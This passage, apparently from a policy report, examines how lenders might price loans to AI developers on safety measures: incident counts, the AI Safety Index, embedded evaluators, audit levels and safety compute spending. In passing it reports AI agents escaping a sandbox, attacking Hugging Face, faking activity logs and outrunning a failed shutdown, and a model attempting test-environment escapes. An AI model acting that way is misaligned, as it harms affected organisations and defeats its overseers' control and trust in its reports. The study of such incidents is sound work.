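The official's conclusion is debatable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the statute excludes only deception, and only in evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deceiving the developer. A bank and a borrower could have a long and expensive legal dispute over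 whether this also showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The contract would also have to say what counts as one incident. About 1,200 agents found the message board that the attackers used, 700 joined the attack, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. A lender could count that as 1, 700 or 17,000 incidents. Counting one incident per underlying cause is probably the most sensible rule, but someone would have to investigate the cause first.

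### How little one year's count reveals

Suppose the parties settle on a strict definition under which a developer can expect two incidents a year. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. With λ incidents expected, the chance of having exactly k is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, so the chance of a year with no incidents is e^(−λ).

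Now suppose the developer does excellent work and halves the true risk, so that it can expect one incident a year.

| Incidents in the year | Risk unchanged (two expected) | Risk halved (one expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| One | 27.1% | 36.8% |
| Two or more | 59.4% | 26.4% |

A developer has a 13.5% chance of a year without incidents if it changes nothing, and a 36.8% chance if it halves its risk. If a lender initially thinks these two cases are equally likely, a year without incidents should raise its confidence that the risk has halved from 50% to about 73%. This is some evidence of improvement, but few banks would want to base a price on it.

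The randomness also weakens the incentive. On the $1 billion loan from the first section, meeting the target rather than missing it is worth $1 million a year. If the target is zero incidents, halving the risk raises the developer's chance of meeting it by only 23 percentage points, for an expected gain of $233,000. With a target of "no more than one," the expected gain is $330,000. Even with a 400-basis-point difference, which would put $40 million at stake, halving the risk under the zero target would earn the developer only an expected $9.3 million.

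Counting over the whole five-year loan helps, because the unchanged developer can then expect ten incidents and the improved one five. With a target of no more than seven, the unchanged developer passes 22% of the time and the improved one 87%. But the lenders would learn the result only as the loan ended, with no interest left to adjust, so they would have to hold back a payment until then.

These figures assume that everything except safety stays constant, which makes incident counts look more useful for AI than they are. If a developer runs twice as many agents and halves the risk per agent, its expected number of incidents stays the same. A rate, such as incidents per million agent runs, would account for this, but a company could improve its rate by adding millions of trivial runs. Incidents also come in clusters when one flaw affects many systems, which makes a yearly count noisier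 than the Poisson figures suggest.

Better monitoring can make a safer company look worse. A developer might have ten incidents a year and notice two of them. If it then improves its controls, so that only five happen, and its monitoring, so that it notices four, its reported number doubles even though the true number has halved.

Counting minor events would solve the sampling problem. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of certain runs. Over 200,000 such runs, that would be 3,000 attempts, with random variation of only about 2%. But Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model could not solve them without escaping, and an easier set would have given a lower figure. A lender using such a count would therefore be relying on a test designed by the developer.

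### What injury rates show about paying for low counts

Lenders have some experience with safety counts. In 2021 the mining company Teck Resources tied the pricing of a $4 billion credit facility to three measures, including its number of high-potential safety incidents (events that could have caused serious harm). The more familiar industrial measure is the total recordable injury rate, the number of injuries beyond first aid per 200,000 hours worked (roughly a year's work for 100 people).

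The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) has the same statistical weakness, despite far more data. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell et al., 2021) analysed 17 years of records covering more than three trillion hours of work. It concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and it found no association between recordable injuries and deaths. It advised companies against using the rate to compare contractors or set incentives. An AI developer with two incidents a year has much less data than a construction company with hundreds of injuries.

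Workers and managers also leave injuries out of the records. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims. Companies with a poor safety climate had failed to record 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. Lenders ranking these contractors by their official rates could easily have favored the less safe ones.

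The evidence that payment itself causes under-reporting is limited. In *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace* (1999), Pransky and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the industrial workers they surveyed had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year, though 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties because of one. They judged that safety incentives had discouraged reporting, indirectly but significantly. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies that tested for a link between incentive programs and injury reporting, and neither detected one. The experts it interviewed still thought that bonuses for low injury rates could suppress reports.

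AI developers could probably under-report incidents more easily than building contractors can. A hospital may have its own record of a worker's injury, but a company may hold all the records of a model misbehaving on its internal network. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures in July 2026. A loan whose terms depended on the number of publicly disclosed incidents would have favoured every developer that had disclosed none. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that Meta and others have since disclosed events of their own.

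Even an honestly reported count can mislead if it covers the wrong kind of event. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery's recordable injury rate had been low and improving. But that rate mostly reflects slips, falls and cuts, whereas the explosion came from a failure of process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic material inside the equipment. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concluded that reliance on the low injury rate had given managers a false picture of safety. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found the same mistake across BP's American refineries.

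A lender to an AI developer could repeat this mistake by counting incidents that are easy to see, such as offensive chatbot answers or publicized jailbreaks. The developer could reduce those to nearly zero while its containment of experimental models got worse.

### Near misses, prompt reports and time to correction

The Chemical Safety Board also found that the equipment involved at Texas City had released flammable material in eight serious incidents over the previous decade. None of these had led to a disaster, so they barely affected the injury statistics. The oil industry later adopted a standard that counts releases from equipment in tiers of severity, even when nobody is hurt.

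A loan could use a similar scale for containment. The most serious level would be a model acting on another organization's systems without permission, as at Hugging Face. The next would be a model reaching an outside network without doing known harm, as in the September event, followed by attempts that the controls blocked. Near misses of this kind are more frequent than disasters and plausibly share their causes. But it is unclear whether the lender should reward a higher or a lower count, because more blocked attempts might mean a more dangerous model, better monitoring, or more testing. Charging for each one would also give staff a reason to stop logging them.

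Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on aviation when it recommended that governments collect reports of AI incidents. A loan could similarly charge the developer nothing for an incident it reports promptly and a large sum for one it conceals. To exceed the legal duty to report, the loan might set a deadline of 72 hours, and its definition of an incident would have to cover events like September's.

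The penalty for hiding an incident has to be large because concealment often works. Suppose an honest report costs the developer $5 million in lost business, and outsiders discover 20% of hidden incidents. Hiding an incident then has an expected cost of $1 million in lost business plus 20% of the penalty. Reporting costs less than hiding only if the penalty exceeds $20 million, which is 200 basis points for a year on a $1 billion loan. Ordinary adjustments are only 5 or 10 basis points, too small to change the developer's choice.

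Whether a report counts as prompt also depends on when the reporting period begins. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If the period began with that connection, OpenAI could have met the target by reporting within an hour of making it. Mission Local notes that the company had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. A contract should start the period at the first alert that a competent reviewer would have investigated, although identifying that alert again requires judgement.

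Time to correction is informative with fewer incidents than a count requires. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A lender learns more about the company's controls from those two intervals than from the fact that it had one incident. OpenAI has since said that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

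A lender could check shutdown time without waiting for an accident. An independent reviewer could order unannounced drills, perhaps two a month, and record how long each shutdown took. That would give 24 observations a year, none of which the developer could improve by hiding an incident. The recorded time should end when the model stops, and exclude the time the company takes to investigate and resume. Otherwise, OpenAI's eleven-day pause would count against it, and a developer in the same position would have a financial reason to restart early.

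Drills mostly don't test detection, because the reviewer gives the order and nobody has to notice a problem. The reviewer could also stage harmless rule-breaking and time how long the monitors take to flag it, but staff might learn to recognize the staged cases, and a real model may behave in ways the reviewer did not think of.

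## Grades and findings from outside assessors as the measure

A shutdown drill tests a single control. A lender that wants to judge the whole company could turn to the outsiders who already assess AI developers. Some grade companies, mostly from public documents, and publish a score. Others work inside a company and see far more, but they mostly describe their findings in prose, without a pass mark.

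The best-known scores come from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. It grades companies on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.0 (an A). In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

### How the index produces a score

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human ability), governance, and information sharing. Its staff use company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey sent to all nine companies, five of which answered this time.

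Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know well. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decides how much each indicator counts. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator alone would add about 0.07 to the overall score, as much as Google DeepMind lost between the last two editions. The actual effect of answering is unknown because reviewers don't write down their weights.

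The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say, so it assumes that their official reports are true. It does not grade spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose that spending. It stopped collecting evidence for this edition on 3 June 2026, so a lender who used the edition to test performance in December 2026 would miss both the July attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's loss of containment in September.

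### Changes in conduct and changes in method

The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the latest edition, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
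| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If a loan had required each company to raise its score by at least 0.10 between July 2025 and July 2026, five of the seven companies with scores in both editions would have met the target. DeepSeek would have met it with a rise of exactly 0.10, although it still had an F and no published safety framework. Anthropic, the top scorer in all three editions, would have missed it. If the baseline had been December 2025 instead, only Meta would have met the target.

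The latest scores of the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, moved by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07. These changes are too small for a lender to learn anything from, because a change of reviewers could cause larger ones. Two reviewers left the panel after December 2025 and one joined. If seven people grade a domain, replacing one with someone who grades a full letter lower cuts the domain's average by 0.14. If only four people grade it, the average falls by 0.25.

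All six of Anthropic's domain grades also changed, although its total stayed steady. Its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+. Its safety framework grade rose from C+ to B-, although reviewers in the same edition criticized the company for weakening its commitment to pause.

Between July and December 2025 the institute added four indicators, dropped two, and moved lobbying from governance to information sharing. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- in the December edition, even though the institute credited the company with better governance and fuller disclosure of its whistleblowing policy. Reviewers have generally liked Anthropic's record on legislation, so moving the lobbying indicator may explain part of the fall. In 2026 the institute added two more indicators, on major safety incidents and military use.

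xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh looks like a clearer signal. Its score dropped by 0.52, and if it had kept its December score it would have come fifth. But most of the drop came from governance and information sharing, and xAI did not answer the survey this time. The survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing, which is also the subject of three of the four governance indicators. Meanwhile, reviewers criticized xAI over the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material, which counts under current harms. xAI already had an F there in December, so its worst reported conduct changed no letter grade.

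Meta, by contrast, began answering the survey in 2026 and was the only company whose score rose between the last two editions. It had also published a more detailed framework and run more evaluations, so some of its improvement is probably real. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 even though it did not answer in either edition, so changes in survey participation cannot explain all the changes in scores.

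The scores of the eight companies in both of the latest editions fell by an average of 0.16. The reviewers attribute this to the industry going backwards, but a harsher panel would produce the same pattern, and a lender can't tell the two apart from the scores alone. A lender could pay the same reviewers to grade last year's and this year's evidence side by side, using one set of indicators. That would remove most of the effect of differences in grading method, but the result would no longer be a free public score.

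The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagree. Their comments differ on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where some reviewers found little to evaluate and others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. A lender would want at least the range of grades behind each average.

Letter grades would make the problem worse. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 to 2.28, and its grade in the scorecard dropped from a C+ to a C, but the text of the same document lists 2.28 as a C+. If a step-up had depended on OpenAI keeping a C+, each side could have cited the document in its favour.

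### A publisher with a cause

The institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and it also campaigns. Axios reported that when the institute published the July 2026 edition, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff." A year earlier he had called legally binding safety standards the only solution.

Some of the indicators reflect those views. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another tracks the company's engagement with AI safety legislation. A bank that used the overall score to price a loan would be basing what the borrower pays partly on the borrower's political positions, and many banks would refuse to do that.

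The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest, and it leaves the grading to them. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. A borrower that lost money over a grade would immediately cite such connections, though they don't show that the grades are wrong. OpenAI has come second in all three editions, and the institute praised its external testing.

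A lender could avoid part of the problem by using only selected domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. It would still depend on a publisher that has no contract with either side and can change the indicators, drop a company or stop publishing. DeepSeek no longer had a model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for the 2026 edition, but the institute kept it for "one additional iteration". A five-year loan would need a substitute measure in case the index stopped covering the borrower. A purpose-built measure, such as the Catastrophic Risk Index proposed for AI catastrophe bonds, could at least have rules that suit a contract from the start.

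### Loans priced on sustainability ratings

Banks have tied interest rates to outside scores before. In April 2017 the Dutch health technology company Philips signed a €1 billion revolving credit facility with 16 banks. Its interest rate depended on the company's score from Sustainalytics, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. ING (2017), which designed the loan with Philips, called it the first syndicated loan priced on a Sustainalytics rating. According to a footnote in Philips's announcement (2017), the company had never drawn on the larger credit line this one replaced, so the rating may never have changed what Philips paid.

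The German consumer goods company Henkel used ratings from EcoVadis, ISS-oekom and Sustainalytics for its credit line, according to Societe Generale's *Austrian and German borrowers opt for a guten tag*. But company-specific targets became more common than ratings. Reorg (2023), a credit research firm, found that these targets predominated in the European leveraged loans it reviewed for 2022, where total adjustments had levelled off at 7.5 to 10 basis points in either direction.

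The loan trade associations removed the reference to ESG ratings from their guidance in 2023 and restored it with conditions in 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *2025 updates to the Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles*. Under the LMA guidance, a borrower that uses a rating as its only KPI should explain why that is the best indicator and disclose whether it asked for the rating. An independent ESG rating needs no further outside verification. If the parties treated the AI Safety Index as such a rating, nobody would have to check the arithmetic, and the fact that OpenAI had two different grades could go unnoticed.

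The best measurement of how much environmental, social and governance (ESG) raters disagree is in *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), which compares the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

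Suppose one agency places a borrower in the better half of companies. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 between agencies gives a 68% chance that a second agency does the same. The chance would be 50% if the scores were unrelated and about 95% if the correlation were 0.99. Whether a borrower earned its loan discount could easily depend on which agency the bank had picked.

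Berg and colleagues then sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three sources:

- **Measurement, 56%.** Two agencies assess the same thing with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Scope, 38%.** One agency covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- **Weight, 6%.** Agencies give the same subject different importance.

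Agreeing on weights would therefore achieve very little. The researchers also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well in every category. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The same effect could occur in the AI Safety Index, because its method allows a reviewer to grade the same company in several domains.

The rating agencies agreed least about governance, where their scores had an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental performance. AI safety grades depend heavily on governance, policies and disclosure, so agreement between assessors is probably closer to the governance figure, though nobody has measured it.

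Using several raters, as Henkel did, reduces random error. If the disagreement were entirely random, the average of three agencies' ratings would correlate at about 0.78 with the average of three others, up from 0.54 for single agencies. But AI has few raters, and they overlap. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its own framework domain, so the two could share mistakes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is more independent, but it scores how much companies disclose. Cooperation also varies between raters. Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, but Stanford's team itself had to collect the information on Anthropic.

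Forcing raters to agree may not help. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate, though they think the existing ratings contain useful information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can see much of what the index panel has to accept without checking. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

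OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A delay in reporting could matter a great deal under a loan, even if it does no harm to the public record. If the margin changes on 1 March and the report arrives on 15 March, the contract has to specify which margin applies between those dates. The simplest rule would be to withhold any discount until the lenders have the report, which would also remove the financial reason to ask for a delay.

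Redactions, such as those in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, are harder to deal with. A lender could ask the assessor to state whether the redactions hid anything that mattered to its conclusions. METR made such a statement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It declared that, except where noted, the redacted material contained nothing further that was important to its conclusions, and a loan contract could require the same declaration.

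The rest of an assessor's output is much harder to turn into a price. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which was based on an unredacted version of the report, concluded that the evidence was generally clearly represented but that more analysis would improve some parts. A safety team can use this, but a bank could not tell from it whether to charge 195 or 205 basis points.

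In May 2026, METR published two reviews of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). One covered the existing text, and the other took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. A loan agreement would have to specify which review counts. Lenders should probably prefer the second, since they want the borrower to fix its mistakes.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. Anthropic's August report did estimate the acceleration. In November, METR found the estimate too low but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

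Whether August's report passed therefore depends on the test in the contract. Anthropic passed if the assessor had to agree that catastrophic risk is low, but if the assessor had to find the report accurate, it failed on one of the report's most important numbers. The accuracy test is better for a lender because it rewards honest reporting, and a developer can control the accuracy of its reports more easily than the danger of its models.

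Financial auditors solved a similar problem by ending their reports with one of four standard opinions: the accounts are fair, fair except for a stated problem, not fair, or impossible to judge on the evidence available. AI assessors could adopt the same scale. METR's November review would probably have fallen into the second category. A loan could then lower the margin for the first opinion, leave it unchanged for the second, and raise it for the other two.

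The interest rate step-up for an opinion of "impossible to judge" is essential. Embedded assessors are inside the company by agreement, so a borrower that expects an opinion that would raise its rate could give them less access the following year. With this step-up, the borrower would gain nothing by doing so, because its rate would also rise if the assessors could not reach a judgment.

### Assurance levels and the White House deadlines

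The most developed plan for formal audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The proposal recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole organisation. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
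- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A high audit level means that the auditors examined the developer thoroughly, whatever they concluded. A dangerous company could have a Level 2 audit with terrible findings, so a loan would need one term for the audit's level and another for the auditors' final opinion. In the early years of a loan, though, the level alone would be a reasonable target. A developer can choose to commission a Level 2 audit and has to open its records to get one, and an outsider can confirm that the audit took place.

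Until Level 4 exists, lenders will have to accept some risk of deception. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true, which could happen within days or weeks. Loan margins usually change only once a year. A loan contract could address this mismatch by requiring a fresh review after each major release or serious incident and suspending the discount until the review is complete.

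The choice of auditor also matters. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit the independence of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an official body to oversee the auditors. Lenders could go further and choose the auditor themselves, at the borrower's expense.

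The plan's supporters have interests of their own. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work, co-wrote it. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

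Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six American developers had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

A lender could easily check whether a company had hired an auditor on time, but this target would add nothing because all six companies have already promised to do it. Illinois's new AI law, SB 315, also requires independent audits. The control standards could be more useful. If they are specific enough, an auditor could report whether the company met each one, and the lender could reward the company for exceeding them. If they require only "appropriate" controls, the auditor will have to describe the company's controls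 in prose instead.

| Output | What a loan could test | What it would not reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Index | Whether the score reached a set number | Whether conduct or method moved it |
| Assessor's review | Whether the assessor found the company's report accurate | How serious the remaining criticisms are, without a standard scale |
| Redaction statement | Whether the redactions hid anything important | What they hid |
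| Embedded access | Whether the agreed access lasted all year | What the assessors found |
| Audit at Level 2 | Whether an auditor completed one | Whether the company is safe |
| White House commitment | Whether the company hired an auditor by the deadline | What the auditor will examine |

### An expert panel in the Microsoft-OpenAI agreement

A contract can also appoint experts to decide whether one of its conditions has been met. Microsoft and OpenAI did this in the partnership agreement they announced on 28 October 2025. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches humans at most valuable work. Under the new terms, an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. If the panel verified the claim, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.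 Microsoft could also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030.

Microsoft and OpenAI were thus willing to let outsiders settle a disputed question about AI with a great deal of money at stake. AGI is at least as hard to define as "adequate safeguards", so vagueness alone need not stop lenders from using a panel. But their panel would have met only if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, whereas lenders need an answer every year. The companies also did not say in their announcement who would sit on the panel or what evidence its members would see.

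The arrangement soon lost much of its importance. In February 2026 the companies said that the process for determining AGI was unchanged, but in April they revised the agreement so that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. The payments therefore no longer depended on the experts' judgement, and it is unclear how much the panel still has to decide.

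Lenders cannot replace a safety judgement with a date, but they can limit how much the panel has to decide. The yearly audit would settle most questions, and the panel would meet only when the borrower or the lenders disputed the result. Each side could name one expert, and those two could choose a third. The panel's question should be narrow, such as whether a particular safeguard was in place when a model was released. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a panel could have read OpenAI's framework, examined the evidence on the model's autonomy and decided within weeks. The panel's fees might reach several hundred thousand dollars, which is a lot when the standard adjustment on a $1 billion loan is only $1 million a year.

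## Spending on safety research as the measure

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI. A promise like that looks easier to write into a loan than an assessor's opinion, because it includes a number and nobody has to decide whether the company is safe. But more than three years later, outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

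### The 20% promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. OpenAI called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer.

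OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. Tech Brew says the New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

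Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. It did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved them into its broader research arm so that they would not be isolated.

In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz that summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise, so it did not have to give a percentage. NDTV quotes Sam Altman as saying that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", which is a wider purpose than the original one. In 2023 OpenAI had treated the safety of its current products as separate work, but under Altman's wording a filter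 for ChatGPT's answers could count towards the 20%.

### Four readings of one sentence

The timing was also unclear, according to one of Kahn's sources, who said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or a token amount at first and most of it in the last year. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", which fix the base at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. So did Leike himself, whom AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

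The differences are large. A company that has 10,000 chips when it makes the promise and doubles its stock every year would run 150,000 chip-years of work over the four years.

| Reading | Chip-years for safety | Share of all computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the original chips, every year | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original chips, every year | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 2,000 | 1.3%, mostly in the last year |
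| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 30,000 | 20% |

Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise, safety researchers would get 15 times as much as under the least generous. OpenAI's actual growth makes a 2023 base look even smaller, since the company has committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren sent it. The promise's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the weakest version in the last few months by using a small part of the chips it has now.

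The announcement left out five things a lender would have needed: how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the unit of measurement, a year-by-year schedule, a list of the work that counts, and who reports the result.

### What an accountant could verify

Loan terms could measure a company's effort on safety by the computing power, money, or staff it commits, or by safety's share of its research budget.

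| Measure | What an accountant could verify | What would stay open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Payroll, invoices and cloud bills charged to named projects | Whether the projects are safety work |
| Computing power | Chip-hours used by each team, from system logs | What each job was for, and how good the chips were |
| Staff | Contracts and reporting lines on a given date | How people spend their time |
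| Share of research budget | The division, once both totals exist | What counts as research, as well as what counts as safety |

Staff numbers are the simplest measure to check and can give an early warning. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. But headcount depends heavily on how a company organises its teams. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, the team's headcount fell from about 25 to zero, though some members may have continued the same research elsewhere in the company. Headcount also becomes less informative as AI does more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that complete research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

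A developer can manipulate a measure of safety spending whether it counts dollars or computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that compute rented at short notice costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. If a loan measured safety spending in dollars, a developer could assign the expensive short-term chips to its safety team and report a higher figure for the same amount of research. If the loan measured chip-hours, the developer could give its safety team its oldest chips, as OpenAI reportedly did.

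### What company filings disclose

A lender would first want to know what developers spend now. It could start with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which the company tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $18.808 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Sacra notes that these expenses include more than the cost of serving customers. They presumably include the chips that safety researchers use, but a lender can't separate those from the rest.

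A search in early December 2026 found no total for safety spending from Anthropic or any other frontier developer. The prospectus is more than 330 pages long, so it could contain a figure that reporters and analysts missed. The 33 exhibits that Rijo describes include financing agreements, office leases and a donation-matching plan, but nothing about a safety budget. Epoch AI, a research group, divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Its breakdown has no safety category, and it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic.

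Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, but one with a safety-spending target in its loan would have a reason to classify as many costs as it could as safety. Lenders would be wise to ask for safety-spending figures from before the loan talks began.

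### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's 2023 announcement described this as a current technique for aligning AI. It also teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, without which few customers would pay for it. Security has the same double purpose, since protecting a model's weights from thieves keeps a dangerous model out of the wrong hands and also protects the company's most valuable property. (Safety tests have a similar overlap with tests of general ability.)

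The largest ambiguity may be automated research. OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could also do safety research, as the company points out, but it could speed up the development of more dangerous models too. If a loan let OpenAI count half the project's cost as safety spending, the company could meet almost any spending target by doing what it already planned.

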